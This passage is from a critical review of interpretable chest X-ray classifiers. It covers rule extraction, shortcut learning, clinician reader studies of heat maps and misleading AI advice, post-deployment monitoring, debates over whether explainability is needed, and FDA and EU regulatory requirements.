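Someone has to choose and label the findings in a bottleneck. *CXR-LanIC* avoids this by looking for usable patterns in an already trained classifier. The researchers trained an ordinary classifier on top of BiomedCLIP, then trained 100 transcoders to reproduce its activations. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that it reconstructs one set of activations from another. Each transcoder had 15,000 features, for a total of 1.5 million candidates, and at most 32 features per transcoder could be active for a film.

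The researchers kept about 5,000 patterns that responded consistently and seemed clinically relevant, though the paper elsewhere gives the number as 500 to 1,000. A logistic regression then predicts each of five findings, such as cardiomegaly, from 20 to 50 patterns. It computes a weighted sum and converts it to a number between 0 and 1. In principle, a doctor could look up each pattern's weight and the ten films that activate it most.

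About 900 of the 5,000 patterns belong to the categories "device" and "artifact". These categories may be the most useful part of the design. If the effusion score had a large weight on a device pattern, a developer could see the shortcut and set the weight to zero.

It's too early to say whether this works. The patterns have no verbal descriptions yet, and a review by radiologists is planned but not done. The transcoders took both the image and the radiologist's report as input. The labels came from the same reports, so a pattern for "effusion" may partly detect the word, and a new film has no report until someone has read it. The paper's accuracy of 0.88 is for the original classifier, and the main text gives no figure for the one assembled from patterns. The 0.88 is also hard to interpret, because a classifier that always outputs "no" has high accuracy when a finding is rare.

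### Extracting rules for pleural effusion

Ngan, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues (2024), in *From explanation to intervention*, also started from an ordinary network, but turned it into a handful of rules. They trained the network to distinguish 200 CheXpert films with an effusion from 200 with no finding, leaving out films in which devices got in the way. They then simplified it as follows:

1. For each of the 512 features in the last convolutional layer, add up the absolute activations over all positions on the film.
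2. Count the feature as "on" if the total is above its average for the training films, and "off" otherwise.
3. Fit a decision tree that predicts the network's answer from which features are on.

A separate network located nine regions, such as the heart's outline and the collarbones, so that each feature could be named after the region where it usually responded. The first tree used five features: one over the upper central chest, one over the heart, two over the right collarbone and one with no clear location. An experienced clinician saw no reason for the last three to indicate an effusion and replaced them with features over the left and right hilum, where the vessels and airways enter each lung.

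| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity | Agreement with network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 95.0% | 97.5% | – |
| Extracted rules | 93.0% | 96.0% | 98.2% |
| Rules edited by the clinician | 93.0% | 96.5% | 97.0% |
| Rules from features with no clear region | 48.5% | 64.0% | – |

The scores for the rules probably come from the training films. The validation set had only 40 films per class, so sensitivity on it had to be a multiple of 2.5%, and 93.0% is not. The table therefore shows that the rules imitate the network well on the training films, but gives little idea of how they would do on new patients.

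The most interesting experiment by Ngan and colleagues is an ablation of a kind that few studies of radiograph classifiers seem to include. They set groups of features to zero and measured the network's accuracy, which was 96.2% with all features. Accuracy was 94.3% with only the 19% of features that had a named region, and 93.0% with only the other 81%. The network thus used features tied to anatomy, but it also had almost the same information spread over hundreds of features that nobody could name. It would be misleading to call this network either explicit or implicit.

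The rules name anatomical regions, but the features they use are textures rather than radiological findings. The features over the heart, for example, measured how uniform the texture was, and the rules combine several such features. Radiologists look for an effusion at the costophrenic angles, the corners where the diaphragm meets the ribs, because the fluid blunts them. When the researchers kept only the features over these angles and the collarbones, accuracy fell to 54.8%, close to chance. This may be because few features lay there, and the region-finding network did perform poorly on these corners. Still, the edited rules omit the classic sign of the disease, so calling them "clinically relevant" is generous.

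The group's earlier paper, *Closing the Neural-Symbolic Cycle* (Ngan, Phelan and colleagues, 2023), used the simplified models to train new networks. One network, almost 90% smaller, reached 93.8% accuracy. This shows that the task needs few features, but the small network may not follow the clinician's rules, because it learned only to copy outputs.

### Training an ordinary network towards anatomy

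A milder approach keeps the ordinary classifier and changes its training. In *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to make the classifier's heat maps look like outlines of the lungs. A second network, the discriminator $D$, learns to tell real lung masks from the classifier's heat maps $H$. The classifier's loss then includes a penalty whenever the discriminator recognizes a heat map:

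$$\text{loss} = L_{\text{class}} - 0.5 \log D(H)$$

The researchers discard the discriminator after training, so the classifier doesn't need masks when it reads new radiographs. They report more heat over the lungs in its heat maps and a higher F1 score than with ordinary training ($p = 0.012$).

This rewards the classifier for producing lung-shaped heat maps, which is different from having a model of the lungs. The mask covers the lungs whether they are healthy or diseased, so a map that matched it perfectly would light up both lungs evenly on every film and would not show where the disease was. Batchuluun and colleagues warn that a map concentrated on the lungs does not prove that the classification is right.

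The improvement in F1 is also doubtful. As in their other paper, the researchers balanced the classes by adding altered copies of films before splitting the set in half for training and testing. If the split was random, more than four in five of the viral pneumonia films in the test half had another version in the training half.

In *Beyond Classification*, Bai, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared vision transformers given extra training on outlines of the disease, on medical text, or on matching altered versions of the same image. The table gives their results for pneumothorax. They checked whether a network focused on the right place by finding the image patch whose activations most resembled the transformer's summary vector and seeing whether it lay in a box around the pneumothorax.

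| Network | Accuracy | Top patch inside the box |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 0.847 | 4.0% |
| Pretrained with medical text | 0.829 | 7.6% |
| Pretrained by matching images | 0.864 | 5.1% |
| Trained with outlines as well as labels | 0.856 | 12.1% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 0.884 | 41.0% |

Outlines tripled the share of top patches in the right place but barely changed the accuracy. Matching images did worse than the standard transformer on average over three datasets, which conflicts with the abstract's claim that all three methods steer attention to the disease. An ordinary convolutional network beat every transformer on both measures, which suggests that the network's design mattered more here than the extra supervision. The standard transformer's accuracy is uncertain because another table in the paper gives it as 0.789.

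The patch test also measures how closely a patch resembles the summary vector, not whether the network uses that patch. A pneumothorax covers less than 1% of the average image in this dataset, so a summary vector may resemble patches of ordinary lung because there are so many of them. Transformers can move information between positions, as the shape-counting experiment showed. A top patch outside the box is a reason to check for a shortcut, but Bai and colleagues go too far in treating it as evidence that the network relies on the background.

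### Separating disease from a known shortcut

Developers can also try to make the network represent the disease separately from the shortcut. Müller and Berens (2026) compared methods for doing this in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. In their chest-film experiment, the label was pleural effusion and the shortcut was the patient's sex. They chose CheXpert films so that sex matched the label in 95% of the training cases.

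Their network compresses each film to four numbers, of which two, $z_1$, predict the effusion and two, $z_2$, predict sex. Most of the methods add a penalty for statistical dependence between the pairs:

$$\text{loss} = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, D(z_1, z_2)$$

The methods differ in how they measure the dependence $D$. Distance correlation, for example, measures whether films that are far apart in $z_1$ also tend to be far apart in $z_2$. The comparison also includes adversarial training, which Yang and colleagues used. Rebalancing, a simpler remedy, repeats the rare combinations of sex and label during training until sex no longer predicts the label.

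The table gives the AUROC for effusion on the original test films and on a selection of films in which the link between effusion and sex was reversed. The last column shows how often a readout correctly identified the patient's sex from the numbers meant to represent the disease (chance is 50%).

| Training | Original films | Link reversed | Sex identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
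| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Rebalancing and distance correlation | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |

Rebalancing alone produced almost all of the improvement in AUROC, although sex remained partly decodable. Adding distance correlation removed most of the remaining information about sex but raised the AUROC by only 0.01, well within the variation between training runs. Two networks can therefore perform almost identically on a demanding test even if one separates disease from sex much more than the other. As in the experiments on race and age, how well the information could be decoded was a poor indicator of how much the network relied on it.

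A network with separate numbers for effusion and sex is more explicit than one that mixes them, but $z_1$ still doesn't have to represent fluid, the diaphragm or the lungs. The method also works only on a shortcut that someone has identified and labelled, so it would not have helped with CheXNet before a radiologist noticed the drains.

### Does explicitness cost accuracy?

Developers often assume that an interpretable classifier must be less accurate. One argument for this is that the findings in a bottleneck are computed from the image, so they cannot contain more information about the diagnosis than the image does. With unlimited data, an ordinary classifier should therefore do at least as well. If an explicit system does better in practice, as XpertCausal did, the likely reasons are that it had extra labels or that the ordinary classifier had too little data to learn the same relations.

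| Task | Measure | Ordinary | More explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six chest labels, causal bottleneck | AUROC | 0.683 | 0.797 |
| Effusion, rules edited by a clinician | Accuracy | 96.2% | 94.8% |
| Pneumothorax, training with outlines | Accuracy | 0.847 | 0.856 |

These results are evidence against a large, unavoidable loss of accuracy in explicit models, but the first uses a weak baseline, the second was probably measured on training films, and the third concerns a network that is only slightly more explicit. The loss probably depends on the label. The widths of the heart and chest contain nearly everything relevant to a cardiothoracic ratio, so a system that measures them loses very little. No short list of findings settles whether a patient has pneumonia, and a strict bottleneck would discard whatever the list omits.

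Some of the accuracy lost by making a model interpretable may not be worth keeping. In the leakage example, removing the pacemaker from the score raised the loss from 0.59 to 0.67, but a doctor might still prefer that to a prediction that depended on the patient already having a pacemaker.

### Reliability at new hospitals

It would be more valuable to know whether explicit systems hold up better in external validation, but there is much less evidence on this. XpertCausal and the rules for effusion were both trained and tested on films from one hospital. Müller and Berens reversed a correlation, which is a harsh test, but they selected the films from a single dataset, so the scanners and labelling software stayed the same.

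BoneXpert has the best record in new populations. Its typical difference from manual readings was 0.64 years for Chinese boys and 0.68 years for Chinese girls, part of which is the human readers' own error. For the girls, the explicit method still left an average systematic difference of 0.37 years between the program and the readers. These studies compared BoneXpert with human readers, so they do not establish that an end-to-end network would have done worse on the same children.

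An explicit rule should in theory work across scanners, because the definition of an enlarged heart stays the same. But the network that outlines the heart or scores the findings was trained on images from particular scanners and can fail on others. A causal bottleneck also has an explicit term, $P(y)$, for how common each disease is, which a new hospital could replace with its own figures. In the earlier example, an enlarged heart alone gives a 61% probability of heart failure if the disease affects 10% of patients, and 23% if it affects 2%. The same correction also works on the output of an ordinary classifier that is well calibrated.

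An explicit system makes failures easier to locate. Staff at a new hospital could have a radiologist mark the findings on a few hundred local films and compare them with the system's scores. If the scores matched the radiologist's marks for an enlarged heart but not for consolidation, staff would know to distrust the system's diagnoses of pneumonia. However, this check can miss a failure if the scores also carry information about something other than the findings, such as a pacemaker. The scores can then match the radiologist's marks while the diagnosis still depends on the pacemaker.

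## Studies of clinical use

A hospital that uses a classifier has to decide how far to trust each score and how to notice when the scores become unreliable. If the classifier contains an explicit model, staff could in principle check its intermediate findings, correct them and predict which patients it will misclassify. If it doesn't, they have to rely on testing its output through external validation, subgroup results, calibration and monitoring over time.

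### One missed pneumothorax

Suppose a man with a collapsed lung and no chest drain yet arrives at an emergency department, and the classifier gives his radiograph a low score for pneumothorax. Suppose the classifier is the imaginary network from earlier, with one state for a displaced lung edge, another for a drain, and a score of $z = 3 \times \text{drain} + 1 \times \text{edge} - 2$.

If the hospital can read these states, the radiologist may find that both are 0, which gives a probability of 0.12. The network has missed the lung edge, which the radiologist can see on the film. The radiologist changes that state to 1, but the probability rises only to 0.27, still below the threshold of 0.5. The correction shows that the network also gives the lung edge too little weight. Staff can now predict that the network will miss every pneumothorax without a drain, and the developer can change the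 weights. With a weight of 4 for the edge and 0 for the drain, the corrected film would get a probability of 0.88.

If the network's information is only implicit, it has no such state to correct. The radiologist knows the score is wrong for this man, but staff need more cases to find out whether the same thing will happen to the next patient. The table shows an invented audit of 100 pneumothoraces, 26 of them without a drain, about the same share as in Li and colleagues' collection.

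| Pneumothoraces | Cases | Detected | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 74 | 67 | 91% |
| Without a drain | 26 | 13 | 50% |
| All | 100 | 80 | 80% |

The overall figure might look acceptable. The figure for patients without drains is imprecise, but its 95% confidence interval, about 32% to 68%, is clearly below 91%. Staff would find the difference only if someone thought to label drains.

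Checking calibration might not reveal that a classifier relies only on the drain. Such a classifier could give every patient without a drain the same well-calibrated probability of a collapsed lung, even though it couldn't tell which of them had the condition.

With an explicit model, one patient's results could therefore reveal a flaw that would otherwise take an audit of many patients to find. But doctors would have to notice when the software shows them a wrong intermediate result, and most tests of whether they do have used heat maps.

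### Heat maps and a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether heat maps protect clinicians from a biased model. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians reviewed descriptions and chest radiographs of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

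Each clinician was to see two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the clinicians to see heat maps as well. Accuracy without AI was 73.0%, and the table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
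|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Clinicians lost 11 points with the biased model, and the heat maps recovered only about 2 of them. The confidence interval for this difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so a moderate benefit is still possible.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biases, in which the model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The heat map highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. To catch the error, a clinician had to realize that the highlighted bones were a sign of age and that the model was basing its prediction on age. A written statement that the patient's apparent age had raised the score would have spared them that reasoning. Jabbour and colleagues did not test such statements, so their result is stronger evidence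 against heat maps than against explicit findings.

The 9.1-point fall also does not show that explanations do harm, because the fall was larger among clinicians who saw no explanation. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point fall in its case for verifying AI systems instead of explaining them, but omits the larger one.

### Boxes and typical examples

An online experiment in 2022 compared two ways of explaining advice about chest radiographs. The researchers recruited 220 physicians practising in the United States, 132 of them radiologists, and told them that the advice they received came from an AI tool, although radiologists had prepared both the advice and the explanations. Each physician read eight cases, six with correct advice and two with incorrect. One group saw boxes around the relevant parts of the radiograph, and the other saw a typical radiograph of the suggested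 disease for comparison.

| Advice | Accuracy with boxes | Accuracy with typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Incorrect | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes helped physicians when the advice was correct. When it was wrong, boxes made a small difference that was not statistically significant, though two such cases per physician may have been too few to detect an effect. If we take the figures at face value, boxes increase the number of correct diagnoses overall whenever more than a quarter of the advice is correct. Any useful classifier would be correct more often than that, but even with an overall improvement, some patients could be misdiagnosed because boxes made wrong advice more persuasive.

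Physicians who saw boxes also followed the advice more readily and after less thought, whether or not it was correct. No network had produced the boxes, so this extra trust cannot have come from how accurately they described a network's workings. Physicians might find a faithful readout of a classifier's internal states no more convincing than an invented one.

The experiment had no group without advice, so it doesn't show how much the wrong advice lowered accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that does. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms (breast radiographs) with suggestions supposedly from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

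### Reader studies from 2025 and 2026

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) asked 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers to look for abnormalities on radiographs of the arm and hand. Participants judged each radiograph first without assistance, then with a heat map, and finally with the network's prediction and its confidence as a percentage. On radiographs with an abnormality, accuracy was 66% without assistance, 58% with the heat map and 72% with the prediction.

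At the heat-map stage, participants knew which areas had influenced the network but not whether it had classified them as abnormal. This may be why the map did more harm than the verdict alone. But the verdict always came last, after participants had looked at the radiographs several times, so some of the later gain could have come from rereading them. The network was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations, and 43% of participants took part on a phone. The study is therefore better evidence that a heat map can mislead readers than of how often this would happen in a hospital.

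Software can also mislead radiologists by failing to mark an abnormality. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2026), three radiologists read chest films with and without boxes drawn by software. On films where the software had found the abnormality, all three did better with the boxes. The table gives their accuracy on films where the software had missed an abnormality.

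| Reader | Without boxes | With boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 58.3% | 66.7% |
| Radiologist 2 | 66.7% | 16.7% |
| Radiologist 3 | 41.7% | 58.3% |

Radiologist 2 had followed the software on 99% of the films where it was right, and seems to have also trusted it when it drew no box. The percentages are consistent with a group of only 12 films, so the fall may represent six of them. Still, the case of the man with the collapsed lung was the same, and a radiologist who relies on boxes could be reassured when there isn't one.

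Explicit findings carry a related risk. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) reports that correct explanations help people when the AI is right but mislead them when it is wrong. A classifier could correctly report that the man's film shows no chest drain but wrongly report that he has no pneumothorax. A doctor who checked the film and saw no drain might then be more inclined to believe the second statement.

One remedy is to give doctors explanations they can check. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) tested this for pleural effusion, using simulated advice that was correct in 18 trials and incorrect in six. The explanations encouraged participants to examine the evidence on the film. However, each film always came with the same advice, so any difference in how participants responded to correct and incorrect advice could be due to the films themselves.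 Examining the right part of a film also doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis.

Written reasoning seems mainly to help radiologists work faster. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) compared labels alone with a full rationale and draft report. Radiologists who had only a label such as "pneumothorax" still had to reread the film to locate and describe the finding. The full text saved them time, and they rated it highly. But they often agreed with the AI from the start, so there was little chance to observe what happened when the AI was wrong. A language model's rationale also may not describe how the model reached its answer.

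Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 33 that directly measured understanding, 25 reported an improvement. Only six directly tested safety, for example by including cases that the AI had misclassified. Two of the six found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

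In both studies that found a safety benefit, clinicians had to compare alternatives. One study gave them evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed them similar earlier cases. Heat maps did less well in the better studies. Among 35 neurosurgeons reading brain MRI, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% with heat maps added. The further gain from heat maps was not statistically significant.

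The six studies in the review most relevant to explicit models used concept-based explanations, which relate the AI's output to things clinicians recognize, such as anatomical landmarks. In the largest, 46 clinicians at six hospitals used these explanations for ultrasound in pregnancy and found them useful in about three quarters of cases. Seven radiologists who used interactive concept-based explanations for prostate MRI reported better understanding and scored the scans more accurately. In another study, however, 10 radiologists gave heat maps for the same task poor ratings.

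These results are promising, but they come from small studies and from images other than radiographs. A rating of usefulness also does not show that doctors miss fewer diseases. The review rates example-based explanations somewhat too favorably. The most rigorous study of them that it covers had 118 participants, none of them medical experts.

### Explanation and justification

*CheXplain* (2020) began with a survey of 38 radiologists and 39 referring physicians, the doctors who order films and treat the patients. The researchers distinguish explanation, which describes how the AI got from the film to its answer, from justification, which supports the answer with outside information such as earlier films, a CT scan or the frequency of the disease. They found that referring physicians often wanted justification, while radiologists tended to want more explanation.

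For the man with the collapsed lung, an explanation might be that the network found no displaced lung edge. A justification might be a comparison of his film with one from last year, on which the lung reached the chest wall. The hospital can provide the earlier film regardless of what the classifier represents, so doctors can get part of what they want from an explainable system without an explicit model.

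The survey questions about AI were hypothetical, because few of the physicians had probably used such a system. The researchers also built a prototype, which six people tested, two of them medical students. Its output came from a CheXpert classifier, but the researchers prepared much of the explanation by hand. The explanation showed "pneumonia" as a conclusion drawn from findings such as oedema, although classifiers of this kind usually compute all their labels from the same feature vector. Participants described the AI in more detail afterwards, but two wrongly believed it had analysed the patient's earlier films.

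In a 2026 interview study, *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, one participant said that radiologists do not expect to understand the whole model but need to know why it flags something. Another valued knowing which findings the system handled well or poorly, information that subgroup tests can supply.

Physicians' preferences are a poor guide to safety. Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, and 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain its diagnosis. They rated a box combined with a written report above the other formats, but across all formats, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses.

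### Classifiers in daily use

Prospective studies of radiograph classifiers mostly measure their effect on workflow. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (2026) followed eight radiologists who used Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a commercial product that detects 10 findings, to decide which chest films to read first. The study measured reporting speed, not accuracy. A randomized trial in the English National Health Service, described in *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, assigns working days to AI triage or routine care and compares time to lung cancer diagnosis.

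Triage can delay reports for patients whose abnormalities the software misses. *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences* describes a programme that began in January 2025 at a clinic in Singapore and also uses Lunit's product. Radiologists report films that the software labels abnormal on the same day, and the rest by the following day. The clinic's doctors see a heat map and a table of findings, and they can ask for an early report on a film labelled normal if they are unsure. If the software missed a pneumothorax, the patient could therefore wait up to a day for a report unless a doctor suspected a problem and asked for an early one.

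Doctors do not always respond to AI in practice as they do in experiments. Ud Din and colleagues describe a deployment in which 45 emergency physicians received predictions and Grad-CAM heat maps while reading chest films for COVID-19. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses, perhaps because they ignored it or had already reached the same conclusions.

Trust can also change over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans during the introduction of software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. At first, radiologists rejected 30% of the cases the software flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%.

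This could mean that the radiologists had learned when the software was reliable, or that they were checking it less carefully. The agreement rates alone can't distinguish these explanations. The scans were CT rather than radiographs, but a chest-film classifier would have the same problem. If the software influences the radiologists' reports used to judge it, agreement will overstate its accuracy.

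### Monitoring after release

Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, report that the Mayo Clinic has released 17 of its own radiology algorithms into practice and has recently increased its monitoring of them. They note that few hospitals have published their practical experience with such monitoring.

Most proposed methods look for drift, a change in the patients, the scanners or the reporting standards that may make a classifier less accurate. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) reviews several of these methods. One, CheXstray, combines technical data stored with each film, the classifier's predicted probabilities, and a compressed description of the image. It compares recent films with a reference set and raises an alarm if they differ too much.

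Drift monitoring could detect a new scanner that disturbs the scores. It would probably not detect the fault behind the missed pneumothorax, because a classifier that has always missed the condition in patients without chest drains will keep producing the same distribution of scores. To find such errors, hospitals have to compare the scores with correct diagnoses.

That becomes harder if no radiologist reads the film. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (2026) reviews software that separates normal films from the rest without a human reader. The software's average sensitivity was 97.8%, so it would label about 22 of every 1,000 abnormal films as normal. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that radiologists could read a random sample of the films labelled as normal.

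Random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare errors. Suppose the software labels 10,000 films normal, and five of them show a pneumothorax. If radiologists reread 5% of the films at random, their chance of finding at least one of the five is $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%. They could find these errors more efficiently by searching hospital records for patients who received a chest drain soon after a "normal" film. But someone has to suspect this kind of failure before designing the search, and an explicit model could help by showing that the network depends on drains.

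### Internal structure and reliability in practice

None of these deployment studies measured a classifier's internal representations and then tested whether they predicted its errors on patients. CheXstray's compressed descriptions come from a separate network, so they show that the radiographs have changed but not how the classifier represents them.

Yang and colleagues come closest to linking internal encoding with reliability at new hospitals. As described earlier, choosing networks that encoded less about age, race or sex led to smaller fairness gaps on outside datasets. Networks with a higher AUROC on MIMIC-CXR generally had a higher AUROC elsewhere too, but their fairness did not transfer as consistently. Measuring what a network encoded therefore helped predict its fairness on outside datasets, while its AUROC on MIMIC-CXR did not.

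Neither the study by Yang and colleagues nor the studies of BoneXpert provide evidence that explicit models are more reliable. Yang and colleagues used archived films and measured information that a disease classifier should not need, rather than whether it had separate states for the heart or lungs. The BoneXpert studies included no comparison with an end-to-end network.

To test this directly, researchers would take several classifiers with similar AUROCs, measure how well each one's internal states track the lung edge and the drain, and use those measurements to predict which patients each classifier would miss. They would then compare the predictions with the actual misses at new hospitals. If the predictions did no better than ordinary subgroup tests, the extra work of examining internal states would be hard to justify for this purpose.

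### Is understanding necessary?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that, for high-stakes decisions, developers should build interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. A separate explanation cannot match the original model in every case, because it would then be the same model. Doctors therefore can't know whether the explanation is right for a particular patient. Rudin also disputes that interpretable models are generally less accurate.

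Rudin's argument about accuracy is strongest for data such as age and blood pressure, which already have a clear meaning. A radiograph consists only of pixels, so an opaque network usually has to find the heart or the lung edge before an interpretable rule can use it. In the case of the missed pneumothorax, the error could have occurred in that opaque step. Rudin could answer that a doctor can at least check the step's result against the film.

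In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam took nearly the opposite view of clinical practice, arguing that current explanation methods cannot reassure a doctor about an individual decision and that hospitals should rely on thorough validation. When a heat map covers the right part of the lung, people tend to assume that the network found what they would have looked for there. The results of Jabbour and colleagues support this concern.

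But validation also depends on understanding. Oakden-Rayner's own team thought to test CheXNet separately on patients without drains only after a radiologist had examined its errors. The three also criticize only current methods, which leaves open whether better access to a network's internal states could help.

The philosopher Alex John London defended opaque systems in 2019 by comparing them with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they have often adopted treatments because of a plausible theory, only for trials to show that the treatments were useless or harmful. On this view, careful evidence that a classifier works matters more than a convincing account of how it works.

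The comparison between classifiers and drugs is weakest when a classifier moves to a new hospital. Aspirin acts through much the same biology in Boston and Alicante, even if no one understands it, but a classifier may have learned a cue from one hospital's scanners or treatment habits. Drug trials also usually measure patient outcomes, while most tests of classifiers measure agreement with labels. London's position still holds despite this objection if hospitals test each classifier where they intend to use it, though this is difficult to do.

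Durán and Jongsma argued in 2021 that doctors can be justified in trusting an opaque algorithm if it is reliable. Evidence of reliability can come from validation, robustness tests, expert knowledge and a record of successful use. They added that a reliable result does not by itself determine what a doctor ought to do, so clinical judgment is still needed.

But reliability depends on the group of patients. The classifier in the invented audit detects 80% of all pneumothoraces but only 50% of those without drains. The second figure is the relevant one for the man in the emergency department, and it could be worse still for some smaller group. A doctor can't tell from reliability alone which group matters. Durán and Jongsma can reply that their account includes expert knowledge, but this brings back some of the understanding that their argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

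*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* collects other arguments on both sides, including the position that explainability is a way to establish trust and control rather than an end in itself. This seems the most useful approach to the dispute. A hospital can then ask whether access to a classifier's internal states helps staff catch errors that their other checks miss. No one has yet shown that it does in routine use with radiographs.

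### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates radiograph classifiers as medical devices. According to the University of Michigan, the FDA has called for developers to make the logic of AI models transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review the reasoning. US law similarly exempts some decision-support software from device regulation if doctors can review the basis for its advice. This exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, however explainable it is.

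FDA rules require manufacturers of software that triages radiographs to describe the algorithm's inputs, outputs, main components and limitations, and to provide the results of performance tests. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA also recommended that manufacturers report performance for relevant subgroups and plan how to monitor it after release.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an independent assessment, or a safety component of one. Providers of high-risk systems must make the output clear enough for users to interpret and use properly. They must also state the system's accuracy and known risks, allow for human oversight, and monitor performance after release. Their technical documentation must describe the system's general logic and main design choices.

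These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. In the meantime, existing EU device rules require manufacturers to provide clinical evidence and monitor their products after sale.

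Neither the FDA nor the EU requires a manufacturer to show what a classifier's activations represent. A classifier that measures the heart and one that adds up clues could therefore meet the same requirements.
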